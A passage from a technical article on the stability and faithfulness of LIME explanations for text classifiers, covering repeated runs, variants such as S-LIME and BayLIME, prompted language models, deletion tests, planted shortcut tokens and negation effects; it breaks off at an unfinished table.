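Most classifiers compute a raw score for each label, then convert the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probability depends on the difference between the scores, called the log-odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, 2 to 0.88 and 4 to 0.98.

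A simple classifier might start with log-odds of 0 and add 2 for "perfect" and 2 for "superb". If LIME explains the log-odds, each word gets a weight of 2 and the surrogate fits exactly. If LIME explains the probability and weights all four masks equally, each word gets a weight of 0.24, although deleting one of them from the full text lowers the probability by only 0.10. The words contribute independently to the log-odds, but each adds less to the probability when the other is present because the probability cannot rise above 1.

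Log-odds are useful when the classifier is very confident, because changes in probability are then easy to miss. Deleting a word that adds 2 to the log-odds of a review, for example, lowers the log-odds from 8 to 6 but the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. But a change in probability that small rarely matters to anyone using the classifier, and probabilities are much easier to understand. With more than two labels, a label's raw score can also mislead, since it can rise while the label's probability falls because another label's score rose more.

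Probabilities have another advantage when a classifier averages the outputs of several models. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, if LIME keeps all the words, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. So if a random forest averages its trees' probabilities, its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This does not hold if the forest's probability is converted to log-odds.

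### A procedure for checking one explanation

The random error is easy to measure, because anyone who can run LIME once can run it again:

1. Choose the output to explain, the treatment of repeated words and the replacement for deleted words before looking at any results. Make sure that the classifier returns the same probability when it gets the same text twice.
2. Run LIME with 5,000 samples and, say, ten different random seeds.
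3. For each word, record its average weight, its lowest and highest weight, and the number of runs in which it made the top five.
4. If the top words differ between runs, double the number of samples and repeat. Stop when the lists settle or the budget runs out.
5. Repeat the runs at several kernel widths, such as 10, 25 and 50, and note any word whose weight changes sign.
6. Report the spread of the weights and the settings, along with R².

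For example, "perfect" might appear in all ten runs with an average weight of 0.31 and a range of 0.29 to 0.33, while "truly" might appear in four with an average of 0.03 and a range of −0.01 to 0.06. The finding for "perfect" is firm, but "truly" may have no effect.

Some words will keep changing order from run to run because the classifier depends on them almost equally. Reporting them as tied is more accurate than adding samples until one happens to rank higher. The repeated runs are still useful, since averaging ten runs of 5,000 samples gives roughly the precision of one run of 50,000.

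These steps hold the classifier and the text fixed. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that LIME explanations also vary when developers retrain the same kind of network with a different seed, so a conclusion about a training method requires testing several trained copies. Burger and colleagues found that small rewordings of a text can change its explanation while the prediction stays the same.

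### Variants that reduce the random error

S-LIME automates the choice of sample size. Whenever LIME is about to add a feature to the surrogate, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates and tests whether their order would probably be the same with a new sample. If the evidence is too weak, it increases the sample from n to

n′ = n · (Z_required / Z_observed)²

and starts again. Z measures the gap between the two candidates relative to its random error. If 1,000 samples give a Z of 0.8 and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME needs about 4,200. The user also sets a maximum, because two equally important features would otherwise keep the program running forever.

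With a maximum of 10,000 samples, S-LIME returned the same top four measurements in every run on the breast tumour case. Zhou and colleagues also tried S-LIME, with a maximum of 100,000 samples, on a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. The Jaccard index between runs was 0.17 to 0.37 for ordinary LIME and 0.78 to 1.00 for S-LIME.

BayLIME adds prior knowledge instead of more samples. The user supplies an initial estimate of each weight, perhaps from explanations of similar cases or from another explanation method, and chooses how many samples it should count as. BayLIME averages this prior with LIME's new estimate. If the prior counts as 1,000 samples and the new data as 3,000, the prior makes up a quarter of the result. The prior doesn't depend on the random samples or the kernel width, so including it reduces both the variation between runs and the effect of the kernel width. The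 danger is that a strong prior makes explanations very stable even when it is wrong.

Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability on images to closeness weights that are almost zero. At the default width for images, a picture with half of its 20 patches hidden gets a weight of about 10^−70. The ridge penalty then dominates and pulls the patches' coefficients towards zero. Their method, GLIME, draws most of its samples near the original and weights them equally, to reach the same answer with far fewer samples. Text explanations with default settings have a milder form of the problem, because their closeness weights fall much more slowly. GLIME would probably help more with narrow kernels.

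### When the classifier is a prompted language model

A developer can also classify text by asking a large language model whether a review is positive or negative. LIME still works in principle, but its thousands of queries become expensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 examples with 1,000 samples each takes 50,000 queries to GPT-4o and costs more than $100. Burger and colleagues needed more than 1,000 samples even for their shortest texts, so using fewer samples to save money probably makes the explanations less stable.

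Liu and colleagues run LIME on a small, cheap model and use the result to explain a large, expensive one. They first compare the two models' explanations on up to 50 texts, and accept the small model only if its explanations predict the large model's answers to perturbed texts at least 90% as well as the large model's own explanations do. For each new text, they then check that both models give the same label, and run LIME on the large model if the labels differ. For GPT-4o on film-review sentences, this reduced the cost by a factor of about nine on average.

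The method does save computation, but it assumes that the two models have similar reasons for their predictions. Even with an average fidelity of 90%, the large model could use a shortcut on a few texts that the small model doesn't use, and people examining a classifier are often looking for such shortcuts. The small model seems better suited to choosing which texts to check with a few full LIME runs on the large model.

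Many commercial interfaces return only text, not probabilities. A developer can give LIME a 1 when the answer is "positive" and a 0 when it is "negative", but if no deletion changes the answer, every word gets a weight of zero. Having the model sample its answer according to its probabilities lets LIME pick up changes too small to alter the most likely answer, but it adds noise. With a limited number of queries, it is generally better to query new perturbed texts than to repeat the same one, because the regression averages out the noise across texts.

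*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) gets around the missing probabilities by querying the closed model once for an answer, then using a smaller open model to calculate how probable that answer would be after various deletions. On 50 questions where people had marked the five most influential words, this method agreed with their choices better than one that kept querying GPT-4o mini, with an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) of 0.51 against 0.37. But agreement with people measures plausibility, and the probabilities describe the open model, so the experiment doesn't establish that the closed model relied on the same words.

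Random variation is a larger problem when the model writes free text instead of choosing a label. Small changes to a prompt can produce disproportionately large changes in the answer, according to *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025), which describes a LIME-like method that may use 1,024 perturbed prompts per input. A linear surrogate fits such jumps badly. Restricting the model to two possible answers and turning off random sampling remove much of this variation.

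Deleting whole sentences instead of single words also saves queries. An IMDB review of 230 words might have only 13 sentences, and 13 features have 8,192 possible masks. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) also work with sentences in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, but they train a separate network on the model's past prompts and answers, so explaining a new answer needs no further queries. They describe the result as observational attribution, not a causal model. Deleting sentences can show which part of a long review mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to "perfect" or to the "a" beside it.

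## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

LIME can return the same words on every run and still misdescribe the classifier, because each run makes the same simplifications. Some checks of faithfulness only reuse the perturbed texts that LIME has already generated. Stronger checks need a classifier whose reasons are known in advance.

### The surrogate's own fit

The cheapest check is R², which Ribeiro's software already calculates for every explanation:

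R² = 1 − Σ π(f − g)² / Σ π(f − f̄)²

The numerator is the weighted squared error that LIME minimises. The denominator is the error from ignoring the words and always guessing f̄, the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. An R² of 0 therefore means that the word weights predict the classifier's outputs no better than f̄ does.

Some work uses R² as the measure of faithfulness. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains a fault detector for energy systems, averages R² over all its test cases. For text, a high R² means that adding up the word weights gives roughly the classifier's output on the perturbed texts. That rules out strong overlaps like the one between "perfect" and "superb", but the explanation can still be wrong in several ways.

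A surrogate can fit the model well on average but poorly near the original text. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tested LIME on half-moons, a toy dataset of points in two crescents. LIME's surrogates matched the classifier significantly worse near the point they were explaining than over a larger area, because the overall shape of the data had influenced them. The same could happen with text, where many perturbed texts have lost half their words. A user can check by calculating the error separately for texts that have lost only one or two words. *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (2020) also reports the surrogate's error on the original input alone. That measure would have exposed the impossible probability of 1.0525 in the "perfect" and "superb" example.

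The fit can also be perfect when no particular word matters. Suppose a classifier adds 0.01 to the probability of a positive label for every word in the review, whatever the word is. LIME would give each word a weight of 0.01, with an R² of 1. These weights correctly describe the effect of deleting words, but anyone who saw "moving" on the list would probably think that its meaning affected the prediction.

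Finally, LIME calculates R² on the same perturbed texts it used to fit the surrogate. This hardly matters with 5,000 texts and a few dozen words, but with 100 texts and 80 words the surrogate can fit random noise. Detecting this requires calculating R² on a new set of perturbed texts.

### Deleting the top words

A deletion test uses the explanation to decide which words to remove, then runs the classifier again. If the explanation is right, removing its top words should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only those words should lower it very little. Researchers call the first measure comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define them for a text of L words as

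comprehensiveness = (1/(L+1)) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)]

sufficiency = (1/(L+1)) · Σ [f(x) − f(only the top l words of x)]

where both sums run from l = 0 to L. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages over a few chosen list lengths instead.

The imaginary classifier from earlier gave 0.95 to "perfect" and "a" together, 0.52 to "a" alone and 0.50 to an empty text. If an explanation ranks "perfect" first, the drops are 0, 0.43 and 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.29. If it ranks "a" first, the drops are 0, 0.02 and 0.45, and the score is 0.16. Even the worst ranking gets some credit, because the last removal always leaves an empty text. A score therefore means little without the score of a random ranking for comparison.

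Zhou and Shah made that comparison for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many subsets of the other words | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

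Deleting the word LIME ranked highest changed the predicted label in 25.5% of the sentences, compared with 3.4% for a random word. LIME also did better than the other standard methods.

Zhou and Shah's direct search, in the last row of the table, poses a problem for all of these methods. It tries words for first place, then for second place, and so on, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It is designed only to score well on the two measures, and it beat LIME on both in slightly less time. Zhou and Shah conclude that people who accept these measures should use the search. They looked for signs that it merely exploits quirks of the classifier and found few. One could also conclude that a deletion score mostly measures how closely a method's own procedure resembles the test. For example, ranking words by deleting them one at a time comes first by definition on the test that deletes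 only the top word.

LIME has a similar advantage, because its weights are both learned from deletions and tested on deletions. If a classifier reacts strangely to fragments, LIME's weights will reflect those reactions and the test will confirm them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this objection in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an explanation predict the effects of some set of changes to the input and that the model have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Perturbation methods fail the second condition because the altered texts are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

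That standard seems too strict for a classifier that only counts words, but the objection is more serious for BERT. In either case, the early deletions give much stronger evidence than those after the fifteenth, because the text is still nearly whole. If removing "perfect" from an otherwise intact review changes the label, the prediction depended on that word.

Deletion tests remain common. *TT-XAI* (2025) used one on 20 clinical texts about long hospital stays, plotting the predicted probability as LIME's top words were removed. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.742 for ordinary LIME and 0.668 for a version that perturbs only keywords and clinical terms. The difference is hard to interpret because there were so few texts and no figure for random deletions to compare against.

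### Random words and a second way of altering the text

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) addresses both weaknesses of the deletion test. It compares each explanation with random sets of the same number of words, and it alters the text in two ways, by deleting words and by replacing them with words from other examples. The replacements exclude words that hint at a label, and they keep the text the same length.

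The test keeps the top 20% of the words and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s(kept words) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's score for its original prediction. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and an empty input 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Replacing the other words with random ones instead gives 0.61, so retention is 0.39. The pair's win rate, the percentage of random word sets it beats, is 92% under deletion but only 68% under replacement. A random explanation would get 50%.

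The main experiments test attention scores (how much weight the network gives a word when it combines the words' vectors) and gradient scores (how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes), not LIME. They cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. The results depended heavily on how the text was altered. For one model on a sentence-pair task, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. In 18 of the 56 set-ups that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random words.

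Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations are the ones people agree with. For three models, they compared each explanation's win rate to how much it overlapped with the words human annotators had marked. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.03. With only a few hundred examples per model, a small correlation is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

Agreement with annotators is therefore a poor substitute for a faithfulness test. Mihaila and colleagues report that their variant scores 0.681 at ranking annotators' words on SST-2, 34% better than ordinary LIME. That puts LIME at about 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The comparison may be unfair to LIME, since the paper gives a kernel width of 0.75 and the default for text is 25. Even if the comparison is fair, LIME's low score doesn't conflict with its good deletion scores on the same kind of sentence.

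In an appendix, Basu and Chakraborty use LIME to explain BERT's predictions on five datasets. On SST-2, LIME had the best score of four methods and was the only one that ever beat random words by a statistically significant margin, which it did in 11.4% of 500 sentences. On IMDB, LIME never beat random words by a significant margin, but gradient scores did for 57.4% of the reviews.

The 0% rates may overstate how badly LIME did. Each test used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If Basu and Chakraborty applied their usual correction for running many tests, none of 500 examples could count as significant unless at least 50 did. LIME may therefore have beaten all 100 random sets on up to 49 reviews and still received a rate of 0%. The IMDB result is still bad for LIME, because gradient scores passed the same test easily. LIME may have done badly partly because it used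 too small a sample of perturbed texts.

### Recovering the words of a simple classifier

These tests all infer the classifier's reasons from its outputs on altered texts. With a simple enough classifier, one can read the reasons directly and compare them with LIME's list.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran this kind of test in the 2016 paper on reviews of books and DVDs, using 1,600 reviews of each kind for training and 400 for testing. They trained decision trees and logistic regression classifiers, which add up a coefficient for each word, and limited both so that no more than ten words could affect any one prediction. LIME then produced ten-word explanations from 15,000 perturbed texts per review. On average, its lists contained over 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A method that removed one word at a time did substantially worse on the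 trees, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction.

The 90% measures recall, so it drops only when LIME misses a word the classifier used. If a tree used three words, a ten-word list with those three and seven irrelevant ones would still score 100%. Both classifiers also looked only at which words were present, and deleting words works best with that kind of input. The experiment shows that LIME seldom misses an important word in such a classifier.

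A second experiment tested the sizes of the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and recorded whether removing all of them from a review changed the prediction. They then tried to predict this result by subtracting the weights of those words from LIME's surrogate. LIME did better than three alternatives for all four types of classifier, including a random forest of 1,000 trees that used averaged word vectors and could not be interpreted directly. This is stronger evidence for the weights than recall is, because the surrogate has to get the combined effect of several words right. However, the experiment again determined the correct answers by deleting words.

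### What the theory guarantees

An experiment can test LIME only on particular texts, but for a few kinds of classifier, mathematicians have worked out what LIME's weights must be for any text that meets certain conditions.

Mardaoui and Garreau assume a large sample and no limit on the number of words. They show that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of the models' explanations. This is because least squares makes each word weight a fixed weighted sum of the classifier's outputs on the perturbed texts. One can therefore explain a complicated model by breaking it into simple parts.

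They apply this to a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and returns 0 otherwise. Writing z for 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is missing, the tree is

z_food + z_about · z_everything − z_food · z_about · z_everything

LIME's weights for each of the three terms have a known formula. For a long text and a very wide kernel, a word gets a weight of about 1 from a one-word term, 0.5 from a two-word term and 0.3 from a three-word term. The three-word term is subtracted here, so "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. All other words get almost no weight. In 100 runs with default settings on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, the weights agreed well with the theory.

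LIME finds the right three words and correctly ranks "food" first. It also gives "about" a weight of 0.2, even though deleting "about" changes nothing as long as "food" is in the review. The weight is positive because "about" would matter if "food" were missing, so the list mixes the reason that decided this prediction with a backup reason that didn't.

Their other main result concerns linear models that use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a common way of turning a text into numbers. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection. If a word occurs m times in the text and appears in N_w of the N texts in the collection, the value starts as

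m · (log((N + 1)/(N_w + 1)) + 1)

In a collection of 9,999 texts, a word that appears in all of them gets a value of 1 per occurrence, and a word that appears in 99 gets about 5.6. The program then divides all the values by the length of the text's vector, so their squares add up to 1.

A linear model multiplies each word's value by a coefficient λ and adds up the results. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's weight for a word is then approximately

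1.36 · λ · (TF-IDF value of the word)

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the model's output and gets a LIME weight of about 0.82. The weight is larger than the contribution because the TF-IDF vector is divided by its length. When LIME deletes other words, that length decreases, so the remaining words have higher values and contribute more than they do in the original text. LIME scales every word's contribution by the same factor, so the weights have the correct order and signs.

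The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel and a long text in which no word dominates, but the formula also matched 100 runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words. The formula applies to outputs that are linear in the TF-IDF values, such as the raw score of a logistic regression but not its probability.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extend the theory to a small neural network with one attention layer. The layer has K parts called heads. Each head gives every word a share of attention, α, and a value vector, v, and adds up the vectors in proportion to their shares. A final layer, W, turns the result into a score. LIME replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words here, and for a word that occurs once its weight is approximately

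1.5 · average over heads of W(α · v − α_h · v_h)

where α_h and v_h are the attention and value that the placeholder would get in the same position. Take a single head in which a word has 0.05 of the attention and W turns its value vector into 4. The word contributes 0.20 to the score. If the placeholder would contribute 0.02, LIME's weight is 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.27.

The formula shows why LIME can be more informative than attention alone. A word may receive a lot of attention and still have no effect, because the final layer turns its value into zero. A list of attention scores would include that word, but its attention would make no difference to LIME's weight. The formula also shows that LIME can miss a word that raises the score, because the weight is close to zero when the placeholder contributes as much as the word.

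The proof covers only long texts in which no word repeats, although experiments with repeated words came close to the same result. BERT has a dozen such layers with other operations in between, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. No comparable guarantee exists for the classifiers that most people want to explain.

### Planting a shortcut

With a full-sized network, the alternative is to train the model so that the reason for its predictions is known in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a film-review sentence on which standard explanation methods contradict each other. One gradient method gives the name "Eastwood" the highest score of any word in the sentence, while LIME gives it the lowest. A developer who suspects that BERT relies on actors' names can't tell which score to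 trust, because nobody knows whether or how BERT used the name.

So Bastings and colleagues plant a shortcut and train the model to use it. They invent tokens that never occur in the original data, take random examples from the data, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label to whatever the shortcut dictates. These altered examples go in alongside the originals and make the training set 20% larger. There are three types of shortcut:

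- **Single token:** one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** those two tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcut types imitate a fault in BERT classifiers trained on IMDB, which learn to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" indicates a rating only when the rest of the phrase is present. Bastings and colleagues also add single invented tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token alone reveals the label.

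They then verify that the model uses the shortcut, with a test set in which every text contains the shortcut and the label always follows from it. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Since the rest of the text didn't help predict the label, the first group must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so they still classified those texts normally. The results were very similar in a further check where the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label.

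The score is precision, the share of the planted tokens that an explanation puts at the top of its list. The top is the first word for a single token and the first two words for the other types. The table shows results for LIME, with 3,000 perturbed texts and the placeholder for unknown words, and for gradient length, which is the length of the vector that records how the output changes with each number in a word's vector. The toxicity data are Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

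| Data and shortcut | LIME on BERT | Gradient length on BERT | LIME on LSTM | Gradient length on LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
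| Toxicity, single token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

When only one token is planted, LIME almost never misses it. With two, it often finds one and misses the other, because a linear surrogate has no term for a combination of words. Its precision with two tokens is 0.59, which is not much better than always finding exactly one of them. A reader would have to go 77 places down the list, on average, to find both.

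Gradient length is clearly better than LIME for BERT, and it needs only one pass through the network instead of thousands. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and it has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports. It also does poorly on the LSTM, where it scores around 0.5 on every shortcut with two tokens. Averaging the numbers in the gradient vector instead of taking its length cuts the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME is rarely the best method for BERT, but it performs more consistently across BERT and the LSTM.

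The number of perturbed texts matters mainly when it is small. For the ordered pair on IMDB with BERT, LIME's precision was 0.44 with 100 texts, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Burger and colleagues found that explanations of IMDB reviews keep changing up to about 4,000 texts. The two results are compatible because finding one or two words that decide the prediction is easier than ranking five words with similar weights.

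The method of removing words can matter more. For the token in context on SST-2, precision on BERT was 0.88 with the placeholder for unknown words, 0.62 with BERT's mask token and 0.63 with plain deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token does badly because it never appears while BERT is trained on the task, whereas the placeholder does. For BERT with 3,000 perturbed texts, average precision over all nine cases is 0.83 with the placeholder and 0.76 with deletion, the default in Ribeiro's software. For the LSTM the two averages are almost equal, so no method is best for every model.

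All of these figures come from one trained copy of each model and one run, so small differences between them mean little.

### Harder and more realistic plants

An invented token that always indicates the correct label is about the easiest shortcut to find. Zhou and Shah tested shortcuts that are harder to spot. They randomized the labels, so that the original wording could not predict them, and then edited the texts to match the new labels. LIME's precision was perfect when they added one strong word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", and between 0.72 and 0.84 when they added a whole sentence.

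In the hardest version, they changed common words throughout the text. They changed every article to "a" in texts with one label and to "the" in texts with the other, changed "will" to "can" or "may", and made similar changes until 27% of the words carried the clue. LIME's precision was 0.63, and 0.54 when they edited only the texts with one of the labels. Random lists scored 0.27 to 0.28. The changed words are the same sort as the "a" and "can" that looked odd in Chen and Ji's film review, and LIME would have shown only some of them.

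Part of the shortfall may not be due to LIME. A classifier can get every label right by using the articles and ignoring the rest, and a faithful explanation of that classifier should leave the rest out. Bastings and colleagues' design is less open to this problem because their shortcuts work only if every planted token is present.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier planted shortcuts were extreme cases. They instead trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Together, the two names appeared in about 0.3% of the training set. Swapping the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and swapping the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy on those from 70% to 33%. Even when a name agreed with the label only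 80% of the time and was rarer still, accuracy fell by 4 points.

This is much closer to a real shortcut, but it is harder to score. The name influences the prediction but doesn't determine it alone, so for many reviews a faithful explanation shouldn't rank it first. A fair test would have to compare the name's weight in each review with the measured effect of swapping it.

Because the results vary so much with the model, the data and the settings, a good score for LIME in another experiment is weak evidence that it will work on a new classifier. A developer can plant a shortcut in a copy of their own training data, train a second classifier on it and see which LIME settings find the planted tokens. This test requires one extra training run and shows whether LIME can find that kind of shortcut in that kind of classifier. The developer still has to assume that LIME works equally well on the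 original classifier, which would have learned any shortcuts from the unaltered data.

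## Negation, context and broken sentences

The additive surrogate that made LIME miss one of two planted tokens also causes problems in ordinary language whenever one word's effect depends on another, as in "not bad". LIME also deletes words, which can leave fragments such as "enormously for moviegoers of any age". Either problem can make a correctly calculated word weight misleading.

### A zero weight for a word that matters

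Suppose that a text consists of "not bad" and that an imaginary sentiment classifier returns these probabilities for the positive label:

| Words present | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.80 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| neither | 0.50 |

If all four masks have the same closeness weight, the weight of "not" is

(0.80 + 0.40)/2 − (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

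and the weight of "bad" is

(0.80 + 0.10)/2 − (0.40 + 0.50)/2 = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.00

So "bad" appears to contribute nothing, although deleting it from the full text halves the probability, from 0.80 to 0.40. The word adds 0.40 when "not" is present and subtracts 0.40 when "not" is missing. These effects cancel, so a weight of zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores a word.

Running LIME again would not help, since this calculation already uses every possible mask and has no random error. The poor fit is the warning sign. The intercept is 0.30, so the surrogate predicts 0.60 for the two texts with "not" and 0.30 for the two without it. Each prediction is wrong by 0.20, and R² is only 0.36. But in a long review, one negated phrase may account for so little of the variation that R² stays high while the weight of "bad" is just as wrong.

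The weight also depends on how often "not" survives the deletions. If a share p of the perturbed texts keep "not", and LIME deletes the two words independently, the weight of "bad" is

p · 0.40 − (1 − p) · 0.40

The weight of "bad" is 0 when p is 0.5 and 0.32 when p is 0.9. A narrow kernel raises p, so it gives "bad" a positive weight, as if the word were praise. If p were 0.3, the weight would be −0.16.

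A user who suspects a particular pair can test it with four calls to the classifier:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For "not bad" this gives 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.80. For the earlier pairs, it gives 0 for "perfect" and "a" and −0.41 for "perfect" and "superb". In a longer text, the user would leave the other words in place. Testing every adjacent pair in a 19-word sentence takes 38 calls: the full text, 19 single deletions and 18 double ones. This takes very little compute, but it would miss the pair "not" and "bad" in "not a bad film", because the two words aren't adjacent.

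### The same sentence with two classifiers

In their 2016 companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a similar example, "This is not bad." They used two classifiers, a logistic regression that worked from individual words and an LSTM. For the LSTM, both "not" and "bad" got positive weights, because only the combination made the prediction positive.

These weights are right about the sentence, because removing either word would make the prediction less positive. But a positive weight for "bad" means different things for different classifiers. A logistic regression has one coefficient for "bad", so a positive weight would mean that the word pushes the prediction toward positive in every review, which is a serious fault. For the LSTM, it may mean that the network handles negation properly. The bar chart looks the same in both cases, but running the classifier on "This is bad." would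 tell them apart.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible model can use a word differently depending on the other words, which makes explanations of different texts seem inconsistent. They suggest that a developer could show explanations only when they accurately reflect the model. If the developer applied this rule with a threshold on R², the explanation of "not bad" above would not be shown.

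An odd weight for "not" can of course be the classifier's fault and not LIME's, since even recent large language models repeated the same answer after a question was negated in 37% to 71% of cases tested by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*

### Why transformers don't simply add

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer such as BERT cannot behave like a sum of word weights across all texts, except in trivial cases, for example when its output is constant.

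The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". In a sum of word weights, each extra "perfect" adds the same amount to the score. But in a transformer, the shares of attention add up to 1, so each head takes an average of the words' value vectors. Because these vectors are identical, their average stays the same however many times the word is repeated, and so does the output.

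The proof leaves out word positions, which real transformers receive, so Leemann and colleagues also tested unmodified models. They generated texts from a ten-word vocabulary, set the labels by adding up fixed word weights, and trained several networks on them. An ordinary fully connected network learned the sum quite well, but the outputs of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 stayed nearly constant as "perfect" was repeated.

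This doesn't refute LIME, which needs only a rough fit near one text. In a more relevant experiment, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from real texts and used each explanation to predict the change in the classifier's output. Their own surrogate, SLALOM, had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. LIME and the other additive methods had similar errors to each other, which may be about the lowest any additive explanation can achieve.

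SLALOM gives every word two scores: a value v, which is the log-odds the word would produce alone, and an importance s, which decides how much it counts beside other words. The predicted log-odds are

F = Σ α_i · v_i, where α_i = e^{s_i} / Σ e^{s_j}

Suppose that "perfect" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "a" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Then "perfect" gets 88% of the weight and "a" gets 12%, and the log-odds are 2.76. Deleting "a" raises the log-odds to 3, although "a" is mildly favourable on its own. In one real review, Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value but very little importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

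With 5,000 samples, the version of SLALOM built for accuracy took 3.8 seconds per explanation, about the same as LIME's 3.9. But SLALOM cannot represent "not bad". Its output is a weighted average, so its log-odds for the phrase must lie between those for "not" (−0.41) and "bad" (−2.20), but the imaginary classifier gives 1.39. Leemann and colleagues say that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

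LIME can still rank words well when the sizes of its weights are inaccurate. In a test that adds words back in order of their weights, where lower scores are better, LIME scored 0.024 for BERT on IMDB and SLALOM scored 0.023. For GPT-2 the gap was much larger, with LIME at 0.230 and SLALOM at 0.050.

### Scoring phrases and combinations

One solution is to score phrases as well as words. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, do this with a method called HEDGE. It starts with the whole text and cuts it in two at the point where the two sides interact least. It then cuts at the next weakest point in either piece, and continues until only single words remain. The interaction score is the four-part formula above, averaged over versions of the text with and without the neighbouring pieces. HEDGE replaces removed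 words with a padding token.

HEDGE scores each piece by running the classifier on it alone and taking the predicted label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. With the imaginary classifier and a positive prediction, "not bad" scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, "not" scores −0.20 and "bad" scores −0.80. A list of word weights could not express that the phrase has a positive score even though both words have negative ones.

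Chen and colleagues give the example of a positive review that BERT classifies correctly and an LSTM gets wrong. BERT treats "not a bad" as a single favourable phrase. The LSTM misses the link between "not" and "bad", and "bad" pushes its prediction towards negative. They also scattered the words of each text's most important phrase through the rest of the sentence. On SST-2 this lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.124 for BERT, but only 0.020 for the LSTM and 0.016 for a convolutional network. BERT seems to rely much more on phrases than the other two models, so single-word weights leave out the most when they are used to explain BERT.

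They also ran a deletion test, removing the top 20% of words and measuring the average drop in the probability:

| Classifier | LIME, SST-2 | HEDGE, SST-2 | LIME, IMDB | HEDGE, IMDB |
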